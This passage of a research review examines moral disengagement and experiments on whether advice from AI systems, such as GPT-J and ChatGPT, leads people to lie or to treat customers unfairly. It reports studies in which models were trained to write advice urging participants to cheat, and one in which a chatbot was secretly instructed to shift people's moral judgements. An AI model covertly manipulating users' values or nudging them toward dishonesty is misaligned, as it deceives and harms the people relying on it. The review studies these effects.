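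Newer experiments use real shocks and let some participants choose freely. In *Only giving orders?* (2018), 35 people decided on each of 60 trials whether another person should receive a painful shock. They gave an average of 29.2 shocks when they pressed the button themselves and ordered an average of 31.6 when they told somebody else to press it, a small but statistically significant difference.

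*Commanding or Being a Simple Intermediary* (2022) compared giving orders with passing them on in the middle of a chain of command. When participants were free to choose, they ordered about 22.5 shocks in 60 trials, whether a human or a robot would deliver them. When they were intermediaries, the experimenter told them to have 30 shocks delivered, and they passed on an average of 27.5, about five more than they chose themselves. But 13 of the 48 participants said they had deliberately disobeyed on some trials, ten of them to spare the victim.

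The result for intermediaries is consistent with Bandura's view that people in the middle of a hierarchy find it easiest to disengage. It doesn't prove his view, because an instruction can change what people do without making them feel less guilty. To apply the result to advice, researchers would have to replace the instruction with a suggestion and measure how much of the increase remained.

### Prison staff and executions

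*The Role of Moral Disengagement in the Execution Process* (Osofsky, Bandura and Zimbardo, 2005) compared three groups of staff at penitentiaries in three Southern states. Execution teams carried out the killing, support teams comforted the victims' families and the condemned prisoner, and a third group of guards took no part in executions. According to La Nación's *Cómo se enfrentan tareas moralmente reprochables*, Michael Osofsky began interviewing guards while he was at school in New Orleans and had completed 246 interviews by the time he graduated from Stanford in 2003.

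The researchers assessed all eight mechanisms by asking staff to rate their agreement with 19 statements, such as that murderers have lost the right to live because of their crimes, or that executions now keep suffering to a minimum. Execution teams scored highest on moral, social and economic justifications, on denying personal responsibility, and on dehumanisation. They agreed more than uninvolved guards did that condemned prisoners had lost important human qualities and might escape and kill again, and that keeping them alive was a cost to society. Support teams rejected the disengaged statements most firmly, and uninvolved guards somewhat less so.

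The support teams, who are closely involved in executions, scored lower on disengagement than guards with no involvement. This doesn't fit La Nación's report that disengagement rises as staff get closer to an execution. A person's role in an execution seems to matter more than how close they are to it.

The interviews show how dividing up the work can spread responsibility. *Moral Disengagement in State Executions*, an encyclopaedia entry by Bandura, describes teams in which one member straps down the left leg, another the right leg, and others the arms, torso and head. One guard attributed the decision to the courts: "It's not up to me to say yea or nay." He was right that the courts passed the sentence. His statement becomes displacement only if he also uses it to avoid thinking about his own part, which he could presumably have declined. Another staff member was troubled by how easy the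 work had become after the first execution: "It affected me that it didn't affect me."

Some of the staff may have had no self-reproach to suppress. One said, "I'd stop if I felt it were against my morals and the bible." A person who believes that the death penalty is just would agree with many of the 19 statements without violating their own standards. This is Dahl and Waltzer's objection again, and it is harder to answer here than in the shock experiments, because hardly anyone would defend electrocuting a stranger over a word test. Staff may also have been reluctant to voice doubts because Burl Cain, who gave the order for lethal injections at Louisiana's state penitentiary, helped Osofsky with the project.

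The researchers compared different groups at one time, so even if the answers measure disengagement, the comparison cannot show whether disengagement made the work possible or resulted from it. People who already held these views may have been more willing to join an execution team. Most of the 50 death-row staff in Osofsky's earlier interviews worked there by choice, PsychiatryOnline reported in 2001. People who could not bear the work may also have left before the researchers questioned them. The Death Penalty Information Center's *South Carolina Execution Team Members Talk of Debilitating Emotional Toll* describes two senior staff who took part in executions and are now too ill to work, and a third team member who killed himself.

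Bandura writes that support staff became more disengaged as they took part in more executions, and suggests that hearing families describe the murders changed their minds. If so, the experience came before the disengagement. But staff who have attended many executions are also the ones who were willing to keep attending, and hearing about a murder might persuade someone that the sentence was deserved, in which case they would see nothing to excuse. To separate these possibilities, researchers would have to question people before they joined an execution team and again several years later, including those who had quit.

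## Questionnaire studies and the dispute over what they measure

The prison staff answered questions only about executions, but most questionnaires on moral disengagement are broader. They measure a person's propensity to disengage, meaning a general readiness to accept excuses for wrongdoing. Researchers then check whether people with higher scores behave worse.

### Two scales

Bandura and colleagues designed their 1996 scale for children. It has 32 statements, four for each mechanism, and children mark their agreement with each on a three-point scale. The statements include claims that it is all right to hit somebody who insults your family (moral justification), that taking a bicycle without asking is only borrowing it (euphemistic labelling), that teasing doesn't really hurt (distortion of consequences), and that it is people's own fault if things they leave lying around get stolen (attribution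 of blame).

The researchers gave the scale to 799 pupils aged 10 to 15 at four schools near Rome. Boys scored higher than girls, but scores did not vary with age or social class. Children who accepted one kind of excuse tended to accept the others, so the researchers added up all the answers to get a single score. This tendency was weak, since a single common factor accounted for only 16% of the variation in the answers.

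In *Why Employees Do Bad Things*, Moore, Detert and colleagues (2012) designed a short scale to suit adults in any setting, though they were mainly interested in work. Its eight statements, one for each mechanism, include the claims that spreading rumours is fine if it protects people you care about, that exaggerating your qualifications hardly matters when others lie so much more, and that people should not have to answer for questionable things an authority told them to do.

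### How strong the correlations are

*Moral Disengagement Among Children and Youth* (Gini, Pozzoli and Hymel, 2014) combined 27 samples totaling 17,776 children and adolescents. The average correlation between moral disengagement and aggression was .28. A correlation of 0 means two measures have no linear relation, and 1 means they rise together perfectly. Squaring .28 gives about .08, so differences in disengagement scores account for about 8% of the differences in aggression.

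If the children are divided into a high half and a low half on each measure, and both measures follow a bell curve, about 59% of those with high disengagement scores would be in the more aggressive half, compared with 41% of those with low scores. The difference between the groups is real, but a child's disengagement score would be a poor basis for predicting what that child will do. *A meta‐analysis of the relationship between moral disengagement and bullying roles* (Killer, Bussey and colleagues, 2019) also found a positive correlation between moral disengagement and bullying, across 47 samples and 43,809 young people.

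Part of the correlation comes from asking the same person about both disengagement and behaviour. Gini and colleagues found larger correlations in studies that did this. Among the youngest pupils in the Italian study, disengagement correlated .52 with the children's own reports of their aggression, .46 with classmates' reports, .38 with mothers' and .22 with teachers'. A child who is frank about accepting excuses may also be frank about fighting. But frankness cannot explain the whole correlation, because some of it remains when other people report the behaviour.

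In the Italian study, the link between disengagement and guilt was one of the weakest. Older pupils with higher disengagement scores expected to feel less guilt, but the correlation was only −.18, compared with .38 between their scores and how much they brooded over grievances. If disengagement works by removing self-reproach, as Bandura proposed, its link with guilt should be the strongest.

The main review of studies on adults at work is *A Meta-Analytic Investigation of the Antecedents, Theoretical Correlates, and Consequences* (Ogunfowora, Nguyen and colleagues, 2022). People who scored higher on moral disengagement committed more workplace misconduct, and the scores still helped predict misconduct after the researchers controlled for traits such as narcissism and psychopathy. Higher scorers also expected to feel less guilt about misconduct, as the theory predicts. After misconduct, however,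 they reported more guilt and shame than lower scorers. They may have done worse things and so had more to feel guilty about. Or people may believe their excuses only until they have acted, in which case Bandura's picture of wrongdoers at peace with themselves is too simple.

The Italian study also compared groups of mechanisms. Delinquency correlated .42 with the statements that make harmful conduct look acceptable and .39 with those that blame or dehumanise victims, but only .19 with those that displace or diffuse responsibility. The last figure doesn't show that "the system recommended it" is a weak excuse, because none of the children's scale's four statements on displacement mentions an authority who told the child what to do. They excuse children who live in bad conditions, lack discipline, swear because their friends do, or give in to pressure from friends. The statement about authority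 in the scale by Moore and colleagues is much closer to the insurance employee's situation, but it is only one of eight.

### Excuses or sincere opinions

A child who agrees that it is all right to fight for your friends is expressing approval of fighting. If children who agree also fight more, the correlation may show only that children do what they approve of. The codebook of the Pathways Study, a research project on young offenders, describes the 32-statement scale as a measure of "attitudes about how one should treat others". Such attitudes could predict behaviour even if respondents do not rationalise what they do.

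The overlap is greatest when the scale and the outcome concern the same subject. McAlister (2001), in *Moral Disengagement: Measurement and Modification*, wrote 15 questions on moral disengagement in support for military action and gave them to 128 secondary school students in the United States and Finland. Scores were strongly related to support for American and NATO military action in Iraq and Yugoslavia. This is unsurprising, since people who think that force is often justified will tend to support particular uses of it.

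Moore and colleagues answer the complaint that the correlation is circular. In four studies they measured misconduct separately from the scale, using outcomes that included a decision to commit fraud and reports by supervisors and co-workers. A statement about spreading rumours does not describe fraud, so the scale can predict behaviour that it doesn't mention. But the studies don't show that high scorers are making excuses, because a person with lax standards might agree with all eight statements and commit fraud without any self-reproach to suppress.

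Other people may agree because they have good reasons. In a later study that Bandura co-wrote, saying that military force is justified when it prevents more suffering than it causes counted as disengagement. Dahl and Waltzer object that someone could say this of the D-Day landings with no risk to their self-respect. The same doubt applies to the prison staff who thought executions were just.

Dahl and Waltzer also interviewed college students about cheating. Nearly all said cheating is generally wrong, and all remembered cheating at least once. About half said they had not thought they were doing anything wrong at the time, often because they were unsure what counted as cheating. Many of the others said they had wanted to help a fellow student, had run out of time, or had needed a good mark. Dahl and Waltzer see these students as coping with uncertainty and competing concerns.

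Their reading is convincing for students who did not know the rules, but less so for the rest. A student might say "I had run out of time" to excuse cheating, and an interview long afterwards cannot show whether the student weighed that reason beforehand or found it later. Dahl and Waltzer accept that their findings need corroboration. Bandura replied, as he often did, that theories of moral reasoning neglect conduct, but this doesn't help distinguish a sincere answer from an excuse on a questionnaire.

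A better questionnaire would have respondents say whether they think a particular act is wrong before showing them reasons for doing it, which neither scale does. Someone who calls the act wrong and then accepts a flimsy reason for it is a much clearer case of disengagement than someone who never objected.

### Whether the excuse comes before the act

As with the prison staff, a survey at a single time cannot show whether excuses lead to misconduct or follow it, so Bandura and colleagues advised caution about causes. They compared their explanation with two alternatives in which a child's general irritability and brooding came first, and both alternatives fitted the data poorly. Neither alternative put the bad behaviour first, so the comparison gives little evidence on whether delinquent children start making excuses after they misbehave. Bandura and colleagues relied on experiments, including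 the shock experiments, to support their view of which comes first.

*Moral disengagement in ethical decision making* (2008) surveyed the same 307 business and education students three times and found that those who disengaged more readily also made more unethical decisions. Spacing out the questionnaires makes it less likely that a passing mood explains the correlation. However, a student who had cheated before the first questionnaire could still have acquired the excuses as a result of cheating.

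*The contribution of moral disengagement in mediating individual tendencies toward aggression* (2014) covers a longer period. Its 345 participants answered questions four times between the ages of about 17 and 25. Those who brooded over grievances were more likely to become violent, and moral disengagement accounted for a significant part of that link. This fits Bandura's order, in which people already have a hostile tendency and the excuse makes it easier to act on.

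Some evidence also supports the opposite order. *Withstanding moral disengagement* examines how misconduct at work becomes routine. In its model, earlier misconduct increases moral disengagement, which leads to further misconduct. This resembles Bandura's account of gradual change, in which the prison guard's discomfort faded with repetition.

Excuses and misconduct probably each lead to more of the other. Even long studies cannot show which came first on a given occasion, because participants answer questionnaires months or years apart and a person can find an excuse in seconds. The order matters a good deal for advice, because a recommendation that arrives before a decision might help cause it, while a chatbot that reassures someone afterwards can affect only what they do next and how they feel about what they did.

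### A trait or a process

Two business ethicists argue that research on moral disengagement has confused the propensity to disengage with the process of disengaging. The propensity is a fairly stable trait, while the process is what happens in someone's mind when they excuse a particular act. Similarly, some people lose their temper easily, but even a calm person may lose it on a bad day.

A review of 56 business ethics papers found that 27 consistently treated moral disengagement as a process, 13 consistently treated it as a propensity, and 16 were ambiguous. Eight of the ambiguous papers described disengagement as a step between some cause and the misconduct, but measured it with a trait questionnaire in a correlational survey. Suppose researchers think that an abusive manager leads employees to make excuses, and that the excuses lead them to steal. A questionnaire about excuses in general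 cannot test this properly, because an employee may have been inclined to accept them long before meeting the manager.

Moore and colleagues explicitly study moral disengagement as a trait. Bandura was less consistent. In 2018 he insisted that it is not a character trait and complained about studies that measured it as one, but he and his colleagues had described their 1996 scale as a measure of "proneness to moral disengagement".

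The two critics define the process as a change in a moral judgement, from "this act of mine is wrong" towards either "the act is not wrong" or "I am not responsible for it". This definition answers part of Dahl and Waltzer's objection, because someone who never thought the act wrong has no such judgement to change. It still doesn't separate excuses from honest changes of mind, such as when an employee rereads the policy and finds a relevant exclusion.

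They also think that Bandura's list of eight mechanisms is too short. They discuss several other excuses from earlier research, and most of these would suit a claims department:

- The law allows it. ("Our terms permit the refusal.")
- The critics are no better. ("The regulator has ignored worse for years.")
- Nobody has objected. ("Compliance has seen these scores and said nothing.")
- The act protects others from a threat. ("If we pay everyone, the company goes under.")
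- The person does good elsewhere. ("I volunteer at weekends.")

A claims program could easily supply the first of these by displaying "Refusal complies with policy terms" beside its recommendation. A study that tested only for Bandura's eight mechanisms might miss the effect.

The critics would remove euphemistic labelling from the list because they think euphemisms either support other excuses or show that someone is already making them. Ogunfowora and colleagues found that euphemistic labelling was more strongly related to workplace misconduct than moral justification or diffusion of responsibility. Both could be right, since euphemisms might reliably indicate disengagement without causing it.

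A single recommendation to refuse the burst-pipe claim is very unlikely to change the trait, or how readily the employee accepts excuses in general, because a propensity is by definition fairly stable. (Training programmes that aim to lower people's scores are a different matter.) But the recommendation could change the process, or how the employee judges this particular refusal, by making it seem acceptable or by making it seem like the program's decision. The propensity may still affect who takes up the excuse, so the same recommendation might sway an employee with a high score but not a colleague with a low score.

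General scales can still help detect the process when researchers compare employees who received the advice with employees who did not. If researchers assign the advice at random, the two groups should have similar propensities beforehand, and a clear difference in their answers afterwards would suggest that the advice had an effect.

### Surveys of people who misuse AI

Two surveys published in 2026 covered people's use of generative AI, such as ChatGPT, to do something dishonest. Neither included questions about whether an AI system had recommended the dishonesty or supplied an excuse for it, so they cannot show that AI advice causes moral disengagement.

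Kırcaburun and Özdemir (2026), in *Moral Disengagement and Unethical Generative AI Use as the Chain Mediators*, surveyed 491 English-speaking adults, mostly in Western countries, with an average age of 44. Participants completed Moore and colleagues' scale and a new 13-statement scale of unethical AI use. Propensity to disengage morally correlated at .25 to .41 with the new scale's three parts. The highest of these correlations is stronger than the average correlation between moral disengagement and aggression among young people.

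The overlap problem also arises here. One part of the new scale, called "Moral Disengagement in AI Use", includes the statement that using AI is different from traditional forms of misconduct, so to some extent the survey correlates one set of excuses with another. Another statement is that the respondent may use AI-generated text in formal tasks with only minimal changes, which is dishonest in a university exam but may be acceptable in an office that encourages it.

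Kırcaburun and Özdemir suggest that AI makes excuses easier because the program does the work and the result looks legitimate, but they did not test this. In their model, they assume that moral disengagement leads to unethical use, which then contributes to compulsive use. They acknowledge that compulsive use might instead weaken people's moral standards.

Messick, Bass and colleagues (2026), in *Motivational and psychological variables related to unethical uses of artificial intelligence*, asked whether people recognised misuse of AI but did not measure moral disengagement. They surveyed 185 people in the United States between February and May 2024, recruiting them through college social media groups and notices on a South Carolina campus. Participants who more readily identified uses of AI as academic misconduct also reported *more* cheating with AI on exams or assignments (a correlation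 of .31) and more undisclosed use of it on assignments (.38).

Messick and colleagues conclude that people who misuse AI generally know that they are doing so. That fits moral disengagement, which requires a standard to break, but it fits other explanations equally well. Some participants may have known the rule and not cared about it, and frequent AI users may have had more chances to learn what their college forbids.

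Cheating with AI also correlated with using AI to save time (.56) and with "external pressure" (.58). For external pressure, participants reported how much circumstances such as pressure from other students or dislike of the instructor would influence them to cheat. A student who blames the instructor may be describing what led them to cheat, or may be making an excuse that Bandura would have called attribution of blame.

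## Experiments with advice to lie or to be honest

To test whether advice from a machine makes people behave worse, researchers can randomly assign people to receive advice to cheat, advice to be honest or no advice. *Corrupted by Algorithms?* (Leib, Köbis and colleagues, 2023) reports such an experiment with 1,817 people recruited online.

### The die-rolling task

Each participant rolled a die in private and reported the number, earning 50p for reporting a one, £1 for a two, and so on up to £3 for a six. The researchers could not tell whether a particular person had lied, but they could detect lying across a group, because honest reports average 3.5 and about one in six of them is a six. The lie is small, but Leib and colleagues cite evidence that people who tell it are also more likely to dodge fares and to miss work without a reason.

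Before the main experiment, the researchers had 367 other people write advice for the participants. Some of these advisers could earn £3 if a reader reported honestly, and the rest could earn £3 if a reader reported a six. The researchers then trained GPT-J, an open-source language model, on this advice and had it write more of both kinds. They picked 80 texts that passed a check for clarity, 40 by people and 40 by GPT-J, with each set split evenly between honest and dishonest advice.

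One group of participants read no advice. In the other eight groups, each person read one text, which was either honest or dishonest and came either from a person or from GPT-J. Half of these groups knew the source. The others knew only that a person and an algorithm were equally likely to have written the text. When Leib and colleagues later offered the participants who hadn't been told the source a chance to earn £1 by guessing it, 401 of 803 guessed correctly, no better than tossing a coin.

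### How much people lied

Leib and colleagues found that reports averaged 3.98 without advice. Among participants who did not know the source of their advice, reports averaged 4.59 after GPT-J's advice to lie and 4.00 after its advice to be honest. So people lied a little without encouragement, and advice to be honest made no difference. Advice to lie more than doubled the amount by which reports exceeded the honest average. Human advice had almost the same effects. Disclosing the source had no effect; participants who knew that an algorithm had advised them to lie reported an average of 4.61.

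To see what these averages mean, suppose that a share *p* of a group reports six whatever they roll, and everyone else is honest. The liars' reports average 6 and the honest reports average 3.5, so the group's mean is

6*p* + 3.5(1 − *p*) = 3.5 + 2.5*p*.

A mean of 3.98 makes *p* about 19%, and a mean of 4.59 makes it about 44%. On this reading, dishonest advice turned about a quarter of the participants into outright liars. Each group had only about 200 people, so the true figure could plausibly be between 13% and 36%.

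The number of sixes is evidence against this reading. If a share *p* of participants always reports a six and a sixth of the others actually roll one, the proportion of sixes should be *p* + (1 − *p*)/6. Without advice, 20.65% of participants reported a six, which makes *p* only about 5%. After GPT-J's dishonest advice, 32.44% did, which makes *p* about 19%.

| Advice (source undisclosed) | Mean report | Sixes | *p* from the mean | *p* from the sixes |
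|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 3.98 | 20.65% | 19% | 5% |
| Honest, by GPT-J | 4.00 | 21.93% | 20% | 6% |
| Honest, by a person | 3.92 | 19.28% | 17% | 3% |
| Dishonest, by GPT-J | 4.59 | 32.44% | 44% | 19% |
| Dishonest, by a person | 4.58 | 38.91% | 43% | 27% |

The two estimates of *p* disagree because many people lied without claiming a six. Someone who rolls a two and reports a five raises the mean but does not increase the number of sixes. If 19% of the people who read GPT-J's dishonest advice had always reported six and the rest had been honest, the group's mean would have been 3.97. More than half of the excess over 3.5 must therefore have come from smaller lies.

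Partial lying is common in this task. *The Rolling-Dice Experiment* reports that in the classic version by Fischbacher and a colleague, 20% of participants lied as profitably as they could and 39% told the truth, which leaves about two in five in between. These partial liars are relevant to a theory about self-reproach because someone with no objection to lying would take the full £3. Someone who settles for £2.50 gives up 50p, perhaps to keep thinking of themselves as fairly honest, or because they think a five will look less suspicious to the researchers. A few may have followed the advice, since one of GPT-J's texts recommended adding "a few points" to the real number and being convincing about it.

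### Justification or displacement

After the task, participants rated from 0 to 100 how justifiable it was to report a higher number than the one they had rolled. Among those who knew the source of the advice, the average was 40.96 after dishonest advice and 28.45 after honest advice. People who read no advice averaged 29.41, according to the online appendix by Leib and colleagues. Ratings were therefore higher after dishonest advice than after none, but about the same after honest advice, and lying itself followed the same pattern. Even after dishonest advice, the average stayed below the middle of the scale, which suggests that many participants did have a standard that lying would break.

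Participants also divided responsibility for their report between themselves and the adviser, on a scale from 0 (participant fully responsible) to 100 (adviser fully responsible). They kept most of the responsibility for themselves, with an average rating of 28.27 for an AI adviser and 26.95 for a human one, a difference well within chance. Those who had read dishonest advice did not give the adviser a significantly larger share than those who had read honest advice. Participants reported higher numbers in the task if they thought lying more justifiable, but not if they gave the adviser more responsibility.

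This fits justification better than displacement of responsibility. If participants had lied because they felt that the adviser had made the decision, the dishonest advice should have led them to assign it more of the responsibility. Instead, the advice seems to have been accompanied by the belief that lying was not so bad here. The texts contained many reasons to believe this. In GPT-J's versions, the task was "just a game", and a higher report hurt nobody and deprived nobody of their rightful gains. In Bandura's terms, these are mostly distortions of consequences, so "justifiable" on the questionnaire covers more than his moral justification, which requires a worthy purpose.

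Participants gave their ratings after reporting their rolls, which prevents a firmer conclusion. A participant who had just claimed a six they did not roll had a reason to call doing so justifiable. The advice might have raised the ratings only by increasing the number of liars, so Leib and colleagues do not draw a causal conclusion. They could have asked some participants for ratings between reading the advice and rolling. A higher rating at that point could not be an excuse for a lie already told, though it might still reflect a decision to lie.

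Leib and colleagues could not ask people who read no advice how they shared responsibility with an adviser. The responsibility ratings therefore cannot show whether having an adviser makes people feel less responsible than they would alone, as Cummings's moral buffer implies. Nyilasy and colleagues predicted that people accept more responsibility beside a machine than beside another person. The ratings showed no sign of this, although a die-roll task has little in common with a case in which a bank has wronged its loan applicants.

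Participants may also have displaced responsibility onto the researchers, who presented the advice with the words "To help you with your decision". Someone who then read a recommendation to lie might reasonably have concluded that the researchers did not mind. This would explain why it made no difference whether a person or a program had written the text. The responsibility scale would have missed this displacement because it mentioned only the participant and the adviser. Many of the dishonest texts also pointed out that nobody would see the real number. A participant who lied for that reason had less fear of discovery but did not necessarily feel less guilt.

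Leib and colleagues asked about guilt, the rating closest to what Bandura meant by self-sanction. On a scale from 0 to 100, it averaged 8.20 without advice and 11.15 after dishonest advice, a difference just short of statistical significance. The advice may have excused the lie despite the higher average, because more people lied after reading it. Average guilt could therefore rise even if each liar felt less guilty than they would have without the advice. People who read honest advice lied as much as people who read no advice, yet their guilt averaged only 4.05. Perhaps people are less willing to admit guilt when someone has just urged them to be honest.

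### Why advice to be honest failed

A completely honest group would average 3.5, so advice to be honest could lower the mean by at most 0.48, whereas advice to lie could raise it by as much as 2.02. The experiment could have missed a real effect, because its results for GPT-J's honest advice are compatible with a fall of up to 0.28, more than half of the largest possible fall. It is therefore safer to say that honest advice had no detectable effect than that it does not work.

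Lack of room to reduce lying is probably not the whole explanation. Leib, Köbis and colleagues (2021), in *The corruptive force of AI-generated advice*, had already run a version with 1,572 participants and an older model, GPT-2. Participants worked in pairs. The first person rolled a die and reported the result, the second saw the report and then did the same, and both earned money only if their reports matched. The first person, who alone read the advice, could therefore tell themselves that a high report also helped their partner. First reports averaged 4.22 without advice, so there was more lying to prevent than in the later experiment. They averaged 4.99 after GPT-2's dishonest advice but stayed at 4.22 after its honest advice.

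The stakes may have mattered as well. In the 2023 experiment, the researchers paid only one participant in ten for the die roll, so reporting a six instead of a one was worth 25p on average. Anyone who lied for so little, with no obvious victim, had probably decided that it hardly mattered, and a reminder about honesty gave them no reason to think otherwise. Higher stakes could change the result in either direction, because participants would find the harm harder to dismiss but would also have more to gain by lying.

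The texts advising honesty were also poor. Several of GPT-J's contained only maxims, such as that honesty is the best policy, and one was about making two dice show the same number. Others contained threats that participants had little reason to believe, such as that "the computer can see everything". In one text, a human writer asked for the true number but added that the researchers would accept any number and would not penalize a false one. This text passed the check as advice to be honest, but a reader could easily have taken it as permission to lie.

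Hardly any of the texts explained how a false report would harm somebody, so the experiment tested general appeals to honesty. It did not test facts that contradict a particular excuse, such as a reminder on the claims screen that the policy covers burst pipes. The failure of advice to be honest in this task is therefore weak evidence against such measures.

The asymmetry fits the idea that people welcome an excuse for what they already want to do. The dishonest advice recommended the option that paid more, while following the honest advice meant giving up money. The insurance employee's bonus would likewise make advice to refuse a claim more welcome than advice to pay it.

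The people who write advice, or who supply the examples for a program, may also gain when readers lie. Leib and colleagues ran four extra groups in which the advisers had earned more when their readers reported higher numbers, though nobody had told them to recommend lying. The researchers used 20 texts written by people and 20 by a version of GPT-J that they had trained on such advice. Lying was recommended in 16 of the human texts and 11 of the GPT-J texts. Reports in these groups averaged between 4.25 and 4.57, and in three of the four they were significantly higher than without advice.

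### Later studies of moral dilemmas

GPT-J dates from 2021 and is far weaker than the chatbots people now consult. Participants read one fixed paragraph and could not reply to it. The notice that disclosed the source compared the program to predictive text on a smartphone, which would have given participants little reason to treat it as an authority. Later experiments used better systems or longer exchanges, but most used imaginary dilemmas in which participants had nothing to gain.

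In December 2022, soon after ChatGPT's release, researchers asked it several times, in slightly different words, whether it is right to sacrifice one person to save five. It argued sometimes for the sacrifice and sometimes against it. (Later versions stopped taking sides on this question.) In *ChatGPT's advice drives moral judgments with or without justification*, Krügel, Ostermaier and Uhl (2025) report a May 2023 experiment that used these answers. Their 1,269 participants judged whether it would be right to push a stranger off a bridge to stop a runaway trolley from killing five people.

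Participants followed the advice whether it was for or against pushing the stranger. After reading ChatGPT's argument for pushing, 70% thought pushing was right, compared with 27% after reading its argument against. The results did not differ significantly when the advice gave only a verdict (77% and 23%), and they were similar when the researchers attributed the same words to an unnamed moral adviser. Krügel and colleagues may somewhat overstate the influence of advice, because they counted only people who could later say who had advised them and what the advice was.

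Advice without reasons worked as well as advice with reasons, which is some evidence against the view that advice works by supplying justifications. Krügel and colleagues suggest that a dilemma is uncomfortable and that any advice offers an easy way out of it. In ratings given afterwards, participants who had followed ChatGPT gave their adviser less moral authority than those who had followed the "moral adviser" gave theirs, but they rated the identical advice as more plausible. Krügel and colleagues think this may be rationalisation after the fact, in which people who have followed a source they do not much respect decide that its advice must have been good. The same process could have produced the justifiability ratings in the die-rolling experiment.

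The two experiments are only partly comparable, because the dilemma did not tempt participants to do wrong. They had nothing to gain from pushing the stranger, and thoughtful people disagree about whether it would be right. Someone who changes their answer on advice may be suggestible, but they have not necessarily violated their own standards, so they may have had nothing to excuse.

*What Should (A)I Do?* (Wolff, 2026), a dissertation at the University of Regensburg, contains the largest set of recent studies. In all four, advice from AI and from people had about the same influence. The first study gave 1,168 participants nine dilemmas of varying difficulty. Advice to follow a moral rule made people more likely to do so, but advice to choose the option with the best outcome had little effect. This seems to conflict with the trolley result, in which many people endorsed killing one to save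 five after ChatGPT recommended it. Part of the reason may be that Krügel and colleagues deliberately chose a dilemma on which they had already found advice unusually influential.

In Wolff's second study, which used 20 everyday dilemmas, both altruistic and selfish advice changed people's choices. But the dilemmas were imaginary, so choosing the altruistic option cost participants nothing, while an honest report in the die-rolling task could cost them £2.50. Earlier experiments that Wolff reviews found that an artificial adviser could promote honesty, with rules working slightly better than appeals to virtue, but the effects were small.

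In the third study, participants received conflicting advice from a person and an AI. Their choices depended on what the advice recommended and how helpful it seemed, not on who gave it. In the fourth study, participants made a decision, read advice, and then decided again. They changed their minds much more often when the advice opposed their first choice. Advice given after a decision can therefore still matter if the person will face the same choice again, as the insurance employee does with every new claim.

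Wolff's first study included people who received no advice, a comparison missing from the responsibility ratings in the die-rolling experiment. People who received advice felt somewhat less responsible for their decisions in the less severe dilemmas, and found the hard dilemmas easier to decide. The moral buffer predicts this drop in responsibility, but it is odd that the drop appeared only in the milder cases, since people have more reason to escape responsibility in a severe dilemma. Feeling responsible for an imaginary decision may also be quite different from feeling responsible for a real one.

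A conversation may make people more honest even though a single paragraph of honest advice did not. In *Brief chatbot interactions produce lasting changes in human moral values* (2026), 53 people rated a set of moral scenarios and then discussed some of them with a chatbot secretly instructed to shift their judgements. It moved them towards both stricter and more lenient standards, and the shifts were larger two weeks later. Discussions with a chatbot that had no such instructions did not change judgements. The sample was small, and participants were judging scenarios, not deciding whether to do something wrong themselves. To find out whether a chatbot can talk someone out of a profitable lie, researchers would have to let people discuss the die roll with it before they report the number, and pay them enough to make lying tempting.

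## Work simulations with recommendation systems

Some researchers have given participants a simulated job, because experiments that pay people to roll a die involve no employer or customer. In these simulations, software suggests what to do, and the wrong choice costs a customer money or is unfair to people.

### The hotel experiments

In *It's not my responsibility*, Jolly, Dunlop and colleagues (2025) had participants work as customer service officers at a fictitious hotel and answer twelve emails from guests. For each email, a system called SmartAnswer offered two replies and the participant chose one. The hotel would judge participants by the bookings they secured and the revenue they brought in.

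Eight of the emails were routine, such as a question about leaving luggage before check-in. In the other four, the guest's interests conflicted with the hotel's. For example, Maria Parsons writes that she used loyalty points to reduce her bill to $160, but the hotel charged her $300. The participant could promise to have the $140 refunded, or could tell her that $300 was the price and that she would get nothing back even if her points had disappeared. When 21 other people rated the replies beforehand, none saw anything unethical in the refund. They gave the refusal an average of 2.95 on a four-point scale of unethicalness, and thought it would improve the officer's performance figures far more than the refund would.

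An email from the hotel's guest services manager told some participants that they had wide freedom to decide how to reply, and others that they had little. In the first simulation, with 276 people, those with little freedom chose the unethical replies more often. SmartAnswer always offered them an honest reply as well, so they could follow the system without cheating the guest.

The manager had also told the restricted group that it was in their "best interests" to keep to SmartAnswer's replies. This sounds like a warning, so an employee worried about their job might protect the hotel's revenue without feeling any less guilty. Jolly and colleagues dropped the phrase from their second simulation, which had 256 participants and measured displacement of responsibility directly.

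In that simulation, participants rated how much responsibility they, a customer and three authorities connected with the task should bear for any bad consequences of the participants' work, from 1 (none) to 5 (complete). They gave these ratings after the first quarter of the emails, all routine, and again at the end. The restricted group felt less personally responsible and shifted responsibility to an authority, which could be a person or the technology itself.

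Participants gave the early ratings before they had any chance to cheat a guest, so they had nothing yet to excuse. This avoids a weakness of the die-rolling experiments. Jolly and colleagues' registered plan used these ratings for personal responsibility but the later ones for displacement, so the displacement result is more open to doubt. They also changed how they calculated displacement after registering the plan, which is another reason for some caution.

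Neither set of ratings covered guilt. A participant who assigned responsibility to the manager may also have been describing the job accurately, since the manager had just taken away much of their say. To separate an excuse from an accurate description, the researchers could have asked participants whether they had been free to send Maria Parsons the other reply. Someone who said yes and still held the manager responsible would be a clearer case of displacement.

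All the participants used SmartAnswer, so the simulations compare two ways of introducing a system and can't show whether people treat customers worse with a system than without one. They are also hard to compare with scenario studies in which people feel more responsible alongside an AI than alongside a human colleague, because those studies vary whether the partner is an AI or a human, while Jolly and colleagues varied how much freedom participants had.

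### Simulated work compared with die-rolling

Unlike a die-rolling task, the hotel simulation let researchers count how many of the four guests each participant treated badly and compare that count with the same person's ratings of responsibility. It also has a named victim and an employer who benefits from the mistreatment, which makes it closer to the insurance employee's situation.

The hotel simulation was less realistic than the die task in one respect, though. Participants in this first simulation received $6 whichever replies they chose, so they gained nothing by refusing Maria Parsons a refund, while people who lied about a die roll could make real money. The performance targets were fictional. Some participants may have refused the refund because they thought an employee with those targets would, and playing that role did not necessarily mean breaking their own standards. The people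 who judged the refusal unethical were also not the participants who sent it.

Participants presumably knew that Maria Parsons did not exist and that they would not be promoted or fired. They also faced only four dilemmas in about half an hour, which is much too short to test Bandura's idea that discomfort fades with repetition. An employee who refused refunds every day for a year might stop thinking about the guests, or might grow tired of their complaints and start granting refunds.

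### How much freedom the system leaves

The drone experiment by Faas and colleagues varied participants' freedom more literally, by greying out some of the six actions on their screens. Participants left with only one action felt less responsible. They could still reject that action, but did so in just 22 of about 700 decisions, probably because rejecting it could not save the drone. Faas and colleagues call this a pseudo-choice. An employer could give a claims handler the same kind of choice with an "override" button that sends the file back to the program that refused the claim.

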